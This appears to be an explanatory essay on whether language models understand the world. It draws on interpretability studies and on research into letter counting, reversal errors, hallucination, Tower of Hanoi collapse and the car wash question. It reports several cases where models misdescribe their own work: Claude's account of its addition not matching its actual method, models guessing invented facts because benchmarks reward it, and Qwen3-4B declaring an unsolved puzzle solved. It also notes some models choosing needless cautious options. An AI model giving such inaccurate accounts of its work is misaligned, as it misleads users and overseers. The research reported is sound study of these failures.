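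In one test, the researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", so Claude had evidently combined two facts. But they also found a shortcut operating alongside this two-step route, which connected Dallas directly to Austin.

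They also traced how Claude added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together the two paths gave 95. When asked how it had done this, Claude described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

Claude probably learned the explanation from people's descriptions of arithmetic, and the method from being trained to get answers right. We therefore can't rely on a model's account of its own reasoning as evidence of what happened inside it. The mismatch between explanation and method suggests that Claude had little insight into how it added, and that its method combined partial rules instead of following the single procedure taught in school. It does not prove that Claude fails to understand addition, since people can catch a ball without being able to explain how.

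Such traces are incomplete. They describe a substitute network that only approximates the original, and the researchers said the traces gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Words the model does not say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported a more general pattern in newer Claude models, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They took the idea of a workspace from a theory of the brain. According to this theory, many specialised processes run without our awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can use.

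Gurnee and colleagues looked for something with a similar role in Claude by finding out which internal states make it more likely to say a particular word. For each layer of the network, they calculated

J = E[∂h₂ / ∂h₁]

Here h₁ is the internal state at that layer and h₂ is the state at the final layer, from which the model calculates its next token. The fraction measures how a small change in h₁ affects h₂, both at the same point in the text and later. E is the average over a thousand prompts. Multiplying any state by J and then applying the model's last step gives a ranked list of words that the state makes the model more likely to output, even if it never outputs them.

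For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list contained "spider", which was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the representation of "spider" for that of "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animal had its effect at an earlier layer than swapping the number. This suggests that the model reasoned in two steps, first identifying the animal and then using it to find the answer, and that the representation of "spider" did not already contain the number 8.

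The model could also use the same representation to answer different questions. Replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In a wider test with countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

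Another experiment used passages in Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared on the list whatever task the model was given. After the researchers swapped it for "French", the model identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into it. A probe would have detected the language in every case, but this representation affected only some of the tasks.

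Anthropic reports that when the researchers blocked these representations in a further experiment, Claude still conversed normally but lost what the company calls its "higher-order cognitive functions". If this is right, fluent language and flexible reasoning depend on partly separate mechanisms in the model, and fluency is poor evidence of flexible reasoning.

Anthropic was studying its own models, whose weights outsiders cannot inspect, but the work has had some outside scrutiny. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop the workspace theory, report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the paper was still changing while they discussed it with the researchers, partly because of their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Gurnee and colleagues say their method is approximate and, in its basic form, finds only concepts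 that correspond to a single token. They take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience, and the Hugging Face article says the findings are not evidence either way. The findings support the claim that Claude has some of the internal organisation that the second notion requires, but add nothing to what Searle said about the third.

Interventions are better evidence than probes, but they have limits too. Researchers choose which states to change, and they may put the network into a condition that never occurs in normal use. If a change alters the answer, the state can influence that answer, but the model may also have other ways to reach it, as it did with Dallas and Austin. Successful interventions on selected prompts do not show that a model's knowledge is coherent overall. To check coherence, researchers need tests like the one with two routes to the same intersection.

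### Degrees of understanding, or many local rules

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding, starting from the idea, common in philosophy, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They think it is a mistake to ask only whether models understand.

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different appearances of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge.
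- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco, and can keep track of changes, as Othello-GPT did with the board.
- **Principled understanding** replaces a collection of separate facts with a rule that produces them all.

The best example of the third level is a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers on a loop of 113, much as a clock adds hours on a loop of 12. On this loop, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. At first the network got the training examples right but did badly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. The training penalised large weights, which favoured a compact method over a memorised table.

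Nanda's team worked out what the method was. The network treats each number as a rotation around a circle, so that adding two numbers means making two rotations in a row. To add a and b, it gives each possible answer c a score that amounts to

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where Σ means adding up the results for five different values of k. The correct answer gets the highest score because the cosine is greatest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. With k = 1 alone, 12 would score 0.998 against 1 for the correct answer, 13. Larger values of k separate neighbouring numbers better but also give high scores to some numbers further away. Only the correct answer scores highest for all five.

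This network clearly did more than memorise. It is less clear that it understood addition, because a pocket calculator also uses a general procedure and few people would say that a calculator understands. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network learned its procedure, whereas engineers designed the calculator's. But if engineers had written an identical network by hand, it is hard to see why it would understand less. It seems safer to say that the network has one important part of understanding. Beckmann and Queloz note that its rule is fixed once training ends, and they treat the ability to find a new rule for a new kind of problem as a separate question.

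Critics can accept all these findings and still deny that models have a coherent picture of the world. In their view, a model has many local rules, each of which works for certain inputs. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "bag of heuristics". The researchers found that models did arithmetic with many neurons that each responded to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and together favoured the correct answer. The two paths in Claude's addition fit this description, and so does the taxi model, whose rules worked well on ordinary routes but did not describe a possible city.

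Beckmann and Queloz agree that models use such rules, and think these exist alongside the more general mechanisms. They differ from the critics mainly in what they call understanding. *Will Multimodal Large Language Models Ever Achieve Deep Understanding of the World?* also treats understanding as a matter of degree, but proposes to measure it by behaviour. A critic who requires a single coherent model would say that the taxi model did not understand Manhattan at all. That standard may be too strict, because people's mental maps of their own cities contain mistakes too. But a driver on a detour can look at the street signs, while the taxi model had only its record of turns.

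The two views imply different patterns of error. A system that has learned a general rule should do about equally well on all the problems the rule covers. One that depends on local rules may solve a difficult problem but fail at a version that looks easier to a person, because a small change in wording triggers the wrong rule.

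## The characteristic errors and their causes

Language models miscount letters, invent birthdays and misread clocks for different reasons, and developers have had much more success reducing some of these errors than others. Critics often list such mistakes together as if they all had one cause.

### Miscounted letters

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked several chatbots how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and told them to give only the number. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten tries. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta AI did about as badly, with some answers as high as 7.

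The models receive the word DEEPSEEK as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, each represented by a list of numbers, rather than as a sequence of letters. A model can learn from its training text that the token EEP contains two Es and a P, but to count letters in the whole word it has to recall the spelling of every token and add up the letters. If it may write only a number, it has to do all this within a single prediction.

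DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, got the count right by first writing the word out letter by letter, which gave each letter its own token. A model that can run code can also count letters with one short command. The error should therefore occur mainly when a model answers without intermediate steps or tools.

### Answers pulled towards common text

In 2023, GPT-4 correctly counted the letters in a string of 30, but it also answered 30 when there were 29. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) attributed this to 30 being much more common in ordinary text than 29. They compared such models to the human back, which is prone to problems partly because the mammalian body evolved for walking on four legs. A model that learned to predict internet text should likewise have trouble with tasks whose answers are unlikely to appear in such text.

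"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including some with fixed rules, where how common the answer is should make no difference. When GPT-4 had to reverse a sequence of words, it was right 97 per cent of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53 per cent if it was not. For decoding a simple cipher, the figures were 51 and 13 per cent.

How common a task was also affected accuracy. GPT-4 could decode "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when each letter had been moved 13 places along the alphabet, a cipher popular on the internet. When the letters had been moved 12 places, a cipher over a hundred times rarer, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but could not multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31.

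Bayes' rule suggests how this happens:

P(s | m) ∝ P(m | s) × P(s)

Here m is the coded message and s is a sentence it might stand for. If a model applies the cipher exactly, P(m | s) is zero for every sentence except the right one, so it doesn't matter how common any of them is. If it applies the cipher loosely, several sentences remain possible, and the choice between them depends on P(s), their probability as ordinary text. GPT-4's remark about the apocalypse is a fluent sentence that begins with the right letter but otherwise matches the message poorly.

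In 2024, the same group tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it was still more accurate and used fewer tokens when the answer was likely text. Writing out the steps makes the decoding more exact, so P(s) has less influence on the answer.

### Facts learned in one direction

A model may answer a question about a fact correctly but fail when the question is reversed. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) called this the reversal curse. They asked GPT-4 to name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, and it was right 79 per cent of the time. When they gave it the parent's name, such as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, and asked for the famous child, it was right only 33 per cent of the time.

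People write about Tom Cruise far more often than about his mother, so frequency could explain this result. The researchers therefore trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as that a fictional person had directed a fictional film. When a question followed the order of the training sentences, the model answered correctly up to 97 per cent of the time. When the order was reversed, it almost never answered correctly, and it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random name.

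This error occurs because training models on a sentence of the form "A is B" adjusts them to make B more probable after A, but not to make A more probable after B. The models could reverse the fact when the sentence was in the prompt, so they did not lack the logic.

Developers can weaken the effect by including reordered text in training, and a model with a search engine can look the answer up. But the usual training method still treats the two directions differently, so a model answering from memory is likely to keep making the error on facts that documents state in only one order.

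### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

Models that do well on school mathematics problems can do worse when the names and numbers change. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 word problems from a popular test into templates, made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and gave them to more than 20 models. Most of the models did worse than on the original problems, and a model's accuracy varied from one set of numbers to the next. Accuracy fell most for weaker models and hardly changed for GPT-4o.

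The researchers then added a clause that sounded relevant but wasn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so he has 190, but some models subtracted the five. Such clauses cut accuracy by up to 65 per cent, and by 17.5 per cent even for o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model.

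School math problems rarely include a number that the pupil doesn't need, so a model trained on thousands of them can do well by using every number it finds. The word "smaller" is also a common cue for subtraction. This fits the idea that models rely partly on local rules, though the large differences between models show that some relied on them much less than others.

Newer models are less sensitive to wording, but it still affects their answers. Switching the order of the items in a query can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, according to Communications of the ACM. In 2026, even the best models in Kelly and colleagues' test were less reliable across related prompts than on single ones. Most models that year also failed the car wash question, in which the short distance suggests walking even though the car has to be at the car wash.

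### Clocks, counts and altered pictures

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes a 2024 test in which GPT-4 Turbo read a clock showing 5:45 as 9:00. When the researchers asked models to draw a clock showing ten past nine, most got the face and numbers right but put the hands in the wrong place. In ClockBench, a larger 2025 test of reading analogue clocks, people gave the correct time in 89 per cent of cases and the best of 11 models did so in 13 per cent.

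One likely reason is that a model learns about pictures largely from the text that accompanies them. Captions usually mention a clock on the wall but not the time it shows, so training rewards the network for recognising clocks but much less for recording the angle of the hands.

A model may also describe the usual version of a picture instead of the one it is given. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues altered familiar pictures, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three in the Adidas logo. Leading models counted correctly only 17 per cent of the time on average, mostly because they gave the usual number. This pull towards common pictures resembles the pull towards common text. It does not always determine the answer, since the models shown purple bananas in Xie and Alanwar's experiment usually gave the colour in the photograph. A colour that fills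 the whole object may be harder to miss than one extra stripe.

Writing out intermediate steps helps less here than with letters. A model can't correct its reading of a clock by reasoning if the numbers that represent the picture don't include the position of the hands. Tools that enlarge parts of an image offer a way around this, but most of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test still came from visual perception.

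### Why models make things up

Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, asked DeepSeek-V3 when his birthday was and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Kalai and his co-authors wanted to explain why models would hallucinate even if every statement in their training text were true.

They start from an easier task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Half of the statements in this task are true ones from the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do the job if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Producing valid statements is in a sense harder than judging them, because a model that writes has to avoid all the errors at once. Kalai and colleagues turn this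 into an inequality:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is how often the model writes something false, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model's statements have a probability above the threshold and how often real text does. It is normally small after pretraining, because otherwise the model could lower its training penalty just by rescaling its probabilities.

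A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio of valid answers to errors, |V|/|E|, is tiny. If a model's probabilities misclassify 40 per cent of statements about birthdays, the model will therefore produce false birthdays nearly 80 per cent of the time.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from other facts and has to have read it. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate on such facts should be at least about as high as the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20 per cent wrong.

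The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has made 100 sightings, 20 of them of species she saw only once. By Turing's estimate, about 20 per cent of her future sightings will be of species she hasn't seen yet. Similarly, the number of birthdays that appear only once in the training text indicates how many of the birthdays people ask about are missing from it. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears in so many documents.

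This doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program with a list of stored answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to everything else. But it would imitate human text very poorly, and pretraining rewards imitation. Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance more often. It has not done so enough, which Kalai and colleagues blame on how developers score their models.

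Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". One study examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Suppose a model faces 100 questions and has a 20 per cent chance of guessing each one correctly. It can expect 20 points if it always guesses and gets none if it always says "I don't know". If each wrong answer lost a point, guessing would have an expected score of 20 − 80 = −60, while saying "I don't know" would still score zero. A penalty of a quarter of a point would make the two strategies equal, because 20 − 80 × 0.25 = 0.

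Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions state how confident a model should be before it answers. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is more than zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, at 0.75 it is 3 (the paper has 2, which doesn't fit its own formula), and at 0.9 it is 9.

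Figures that OpenAI released with the paper show the effect of scoring. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its model o4-mini answered 24 per cent of the questions correctly and 75 per cent incorrectly. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. Scoring by accuracy alone ranks o4-mini higher, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

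More recent rates also vary a great deal. AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions run by the company Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, on the questions it doesn't get right. The rate was 88 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and about 50 per cent for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in early 2026. Because the questions are hard and the models cannot search the web, these are not error rates for everyday use. But they show that developers can substantially change how often a model guesses within months.

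Kalai and colleagues' theory does not cover every hallucination. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer first and then supported it with a false claim. ChatGPT could recognise 67 per cent of its own mistakes of this kind, and GPT-4 87 per cent. In those cases the models had the relevant knowledge but had already committed to an answer. Kalai and colleagues also prove that common scoring methods reward guessing, but they do not measure how much of the guessing those methods cause.

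Many chatbots now retrieve documents before they answer, which helps with rare facts. But the system finds passages by comparing lists of numbers that represent their content, and according to Communications of the ACM, it may pick the wrong passage when several have similar numbers. Another approach is to look for signs of uncertainty inside the model. Hadas Orgad of the Technion and her colleagues trained a probe on such signs and could sometimes use it to recover the right answer when the model gave a wrong one. However, the signs differ between kinds of knowledge, which makes a general detector hard to build.

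### The Tower of Hanoi and the "illusion of thinking"

Many of these criticisms appeared not to apply to reasoning models until Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that these models also broke down on puzzles with simple rules. The researchers avoided the usual mathematics tests because the questions might have been in the models' training data. They used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time.

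In the Tower of Hanoi, the best known of the four, a player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, with a third peg to help. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, one first moves the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, then moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones back on top of it. If T(n) is the number of moves, then

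T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. More disks make the solution longer, but the method stays the same.

The models had to write down every move, and a simulator checked each one. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. Reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with more disks their accuracy fell to zero. As they approached that point, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

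Giving the models the solution method in the prompt made no difference. In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in River Crossing, even though the puzzle with three pairs takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the web contains fewer examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. They concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to reason.

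Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that he says Claude Opus largely wrote. His most damaging point was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. The Apple team had included such puzzles and counted the models' answers as failures.

He also argued that the Tower of Hanoi test measured how much a model would write. Some models stopped partway with remarks such as "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." When he asked several models for a short program to solve the 15-disk puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves, nearly all the programs were correct. He admitted that he had run too few trials for firm statistics.

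Lawsen's argument about length is weaker than his point about the boat. At about ten tokens per move, the 64,000-token limit allows for 12 disks, and he notes that most models failed before nine. The program is also weak evidence, because it appears in many textbooks and a model could reproduce it from memory.

In response, Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper, dropping River Crossing with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. They also pointed out that with eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255. Running out of room or stopping early would not explain an illegal move at that point. They compared letting models write programs to letting a student use software in an exam on integration.

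If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, independently of the others, and cannot repair a mistake, it solves the whole puzzle with probability p raised to the number of moves. Neither side therefore had to assume a dramatic change at eight disks.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of success at 99% per move | Chance of success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
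| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

So a model that is right 99 times out of 100 would appear to collapse at about the size the Apple team reported. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. In its experiment, the disks had random labels, so that a model could not repeat a memorised solution, and the model had to give the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle. Accuracy collapsed in the same way, and the curve fitted an accumulation of small random errors.

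The Apple team had tried to rule out one version of this idea by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token, and it still collapsed at eight disks. This shows that random choice between tokens didn't cause the collapse, but a model can also make mistakes in working out which token is most probable. Claude's results are harder to explain, because a constant rate of error would put the first mistake at about the same place whatever the number of disks, and Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12.

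Small errors do so much damage because a model often fails to detect them. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives the example of Qwen3-4B, a small model, attempting the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi. It made 22 correct moves and then put a disk on top of a smaller one. It continued for another 40 moves without correcting the error and declared the puzzle solved at move 63, although the shortest solution takes 127 moves.

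### What the later tests found

Later tests confirmed parts of both accounts. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave both puzzles to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten attempts at each size. To remove the problem of length, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They had trouble from four disks onwards and often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

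By contrast, when the researchers used only River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, Gemini could get 100 pairs across with a boat for four people, which takes around 200 moves. It had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, because few sequences of crossings work. Lawsen was therefore right that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, but the Apple team was right that the output limit did not explain the Tower of Hanoi failures.

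If small errors cause the collapse, catching them early should prevent it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits the Tower of Hanoi into single moves, asks a model for each move several times and chooses an answer by vote. It solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. The models did not have to plan the solution, because their instructions included the method. The result shows that a system can complete a long task reliably even when the model is unreliable at each step, if something outside the model organises and checks the steps.

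Newer models on their own have the same kind of limit. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles. Beyond a size that varied by puzzle, accuracy often fell by more than 50 per cent, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. They interpret an abrupt fall as a sign of pattern matching, and say that real reasoning would decline gradually. But they also give the formula for accumulating errors, which predicts a steep fall for any system that makes occasional mistakes, however it reasons.

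The clearest recent comparison comes from a different task. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) gave models part of a logical formula and 32 rows of data, and asked for the next term. The models had to work out what the known terms contributed to each row, remove that contribution, and find which three of 12 variables explained the rest. A random guess had a 1 in 220 chance of being right. The method stayed the same, but the calculation grew longer as the number of known terms increased.

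| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol alone | GPT-5.6 Sol with code | Claude Opus 4.8 alone | Claude Opus 4.8 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Code helps because a computer carries out the long calculation exactly, and the model only has to describe it. Koplow and colleagues checked this with two smaller models. They left a working program and its output in the conversation but no longer let the models run code. The models got the next term right less than 1 per cent of the time, and three chances to revise did not help.

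Unlike the Tower of Hanoi, these formulas were random, so the models could not have memorised the answers or a ready-made program for this exact task. They had to write a working program, which answers part of the Apple team's objection to tools. But the models still could not reliably carry out the procedure by themselves, even though they had just described it correctly in code.

### Which errors remain

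The errors fall into three groups according to how well the remedies work. Some errors belong to more than one group, because the same model can fail without a tool and succeed with it.

| Status in 2026 | Error | What helps, and what is left |
|---|---|---|
| Largely removed | Miscounted letters | Spelling the word out or running code; the error can return in instant answers |
| Largely removed, but only with tools | Long exact calculations | Running code or checking each step; models on their own still collapse |
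| Reduced | Answers pulled towards common text | Written reasoning; rare tasks remain harder |
| Reduced | Errors from changed numbers or irrelevant clauses | Stronger models; some rewordings still change the answer |
| Reduced | Facts known in one direction only | Reordered training text and search; recall from memory is still uneven |
| Reduced | Invented facts | Search and a greater readiness to decline; rates still differ widely between models |
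| Persistent | Misread clocks, counts and altered pictures | Better image training and enlarging details; perception is still a leading source of error |

The errors that have declined most are those where a program can do the task or check the answer. Counting letters and moving disks follow exact rules that a computer can carry out. But a program can't check a stranger's birthday without a reliable record of it, and code that calculates the time from the angle of a clock's hands doesn't help a model that has misread the angle.

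## What an error shows about understanding

Critics draw the same conclusion from many different errors. Their argument runs as follows.

1. The model fails an easy question.
2. Anyone who understood the subject would answer that question correctly.
3. So the model does not understand the subject.

The first premise is harder to establish than it sounds, because models choose their tokens partly at random, and one that fails a question may pass it on the next try. The second premise covers every system that might understand something, but almost all the evidence for it comes from people.

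A critic doesn't need the second premise to hold without exception. It is enough if an error makes understanding less likely, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after the error = odds before × P(error | understands) / P(error | does not understand)

How much an error counts against understanding depends on how often a system that understands would make the same error. Suppose a system that understands car washes gets a question about them wrong 2 per cent of the time, and a system that doesn't gets it wrong half the time. One wrong answer then divides the odds that the system understands them by 25. But if the question is so misleading that a system with understanding fails 40 per cent of the time, and one without it still fails half the time, a wrong answer lowers the odds by only a fifth.

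### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has slipped, but still knows the past tense of "swim". An English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin lacks competence in Mandarin. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argues that researchers need this distinction when they compare machines with people.

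Psychologists already distinguish competence from performance when they study infants and animals. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When researchers show them an object floating in mid-air, they stare at it for longer than at one resting on a surface, apparently because it surprises them. A study of the chimpanzee Nim had the opposite result. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers raised Nim among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since he failed even when he didn't have to speak, researchers had better reason to think that he lacked the competence.

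Firestone describes three ways to make such comparisons fair to machines. Researchers can give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each. For example, one image classifier labelled a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle". It had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and when people had to choose from the same kind of list, they picked the machine's label more often than chance.

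Other failures persisted. Nine image classifiers learned to judge whether two shapes touched, but did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. People had the same two answers to choose from and found the task trivial. These were older systems that worked only with pictures, so the result is weak evidence about language models, but the usual excuses don't explain the failure.

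Millière and Rathkopf apply similar reasoning to language models in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024). They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for ignoring obstacles that can make a model fail despite its competence. An example would be judging a model by its count of the Ds in DEEPSEEK without letting it spell the word out. They call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to refuse to count a strategy as real competence because people don't use it. It would be chauvinism of this kind to deny that Claude can add just because it computed 36 + 59 by two unusual paths. They also warn against the opposite bias, being too quick to see human abilities in a model.

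A defender could abuse the distinction by blaming every failure on performance. To avoid this, the defender has to name the obstacle and predict that the failure will disappear once it is removed. That prediction was right for the word DEEPSEEK, whose letters a reasoning model spelled out and counted correctly. The prediction is harder to make for a model that misreads a clock however long it reasons.

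### Errors that people make too

People also fail easy questions on subjects they understand. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, many answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. They fail to use this knowledge because the rest of the question sounds right.

People also judge arguments partly by whether they believe the conclusion. Many accept "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers", though it has the same invalid form as "All dogs need water; cats need water; so cats are dogs". Psychologists call this a content effect. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave people and models three kinds of logic problem, and both answered more accurately when the content supported the logical answer. The errors may have different causes in people and in models.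 But a critic who treats this kind of error as proof that a system lacks understanding must conclude the same about people.

Comparisons can also be unfair because people and models get different instructions. In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2024), Andrew Lampinen re-examined an earlier finding that models handled sentences with clauses inside clauses less reliably than people did. The people had received instructions and substantial training on the task, while the models had received neither. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt, with much less content than the human training, they did better than the people had. His reanalysis of the human results suggested that people may initially have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

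*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses "anthropofabulation" to mean judging other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. Critics are most open to this charge when they say what any person would do but haven't tested anyone.

### The car wash question

The car wash question spread in February 2026, after a social media user put it to four chatbots and all four advised walking. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only five of the 53 models in Opper's test answered correctly across repeated trials. A model may give the correct answer, "drive", because the car has to be at the car wash, or because it has learned that driving is usually the safe recommendation. To separate the two, Li and colleagues also asked models whether someone should walk or drive to the same car wash to buy a gift card.

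They began with seven models whose weights are public, which let them calculate the exact probability of each answer. They defined a score

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

so that a positive s means that the model favours walking. They then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. For coffee, it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. For the car wash, s should be negative at every distance, and if the need for the car settled the matter, distance would make no difference.

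No model behaved like this. In all seven, the car wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee curve (correlations between 0.80 and 0.97) but was lower. The need for the car counted against walking, but a short distance could outweigh it. Six models favoured walking at 100 metres and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving in all six wordings of the question, but its curve had the same shape as the others. Its preference for walking was weak even for coffee 10 metres away, where s was 0.9, which makes walking about two and a half times as likely as driving. The car wash lowered s by 2.5 on average, which was enough to change the answer. Someone who asked only about the car wash would not see this and would conclude that the model had understood.

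Li and colleagues made these models answer without writing any reasoning, so the curves may not show how the models would answer if they could reason first. In their next test, 14 models answered 500 prompts freely, and 142 of those prompts described a situation with a hidden requirement. The models answered 84.2 per cent of these correctly on average, but only 61.5 per cent when the requirement was that an object be at the destination, as with the car wash. On 19 scenarios that came in three versions, accuracy rose from 70 to 84 per cent as the misleading cue became weaker.

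The test also included 141 versions without the requirement, and average accuracy on these was lower, at 73.9 per cent. This suggested that some models were choosing the cautious option whether or not it was necessary. But the two versions of a prompt differed in length by about ten words on average, so something else in the wording could have caused the gap in accuracy.

### One hundred pairs

To rule this out, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs in which a very small edit removes the requirement. In one pair, the only difference is whether the object to be moved is a couch, which is too heavy to carry on foot, or a lamp. Five people rated each version, and Li and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the best action in each version and the edit reversed it.

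They calculated how selective each model was as

S = p_A − p_R

Here p_A is how often the model chooses the required action, such as driving, when the requirement applies, and p_R is how often it chooses that same action after the edit removes the requirement.

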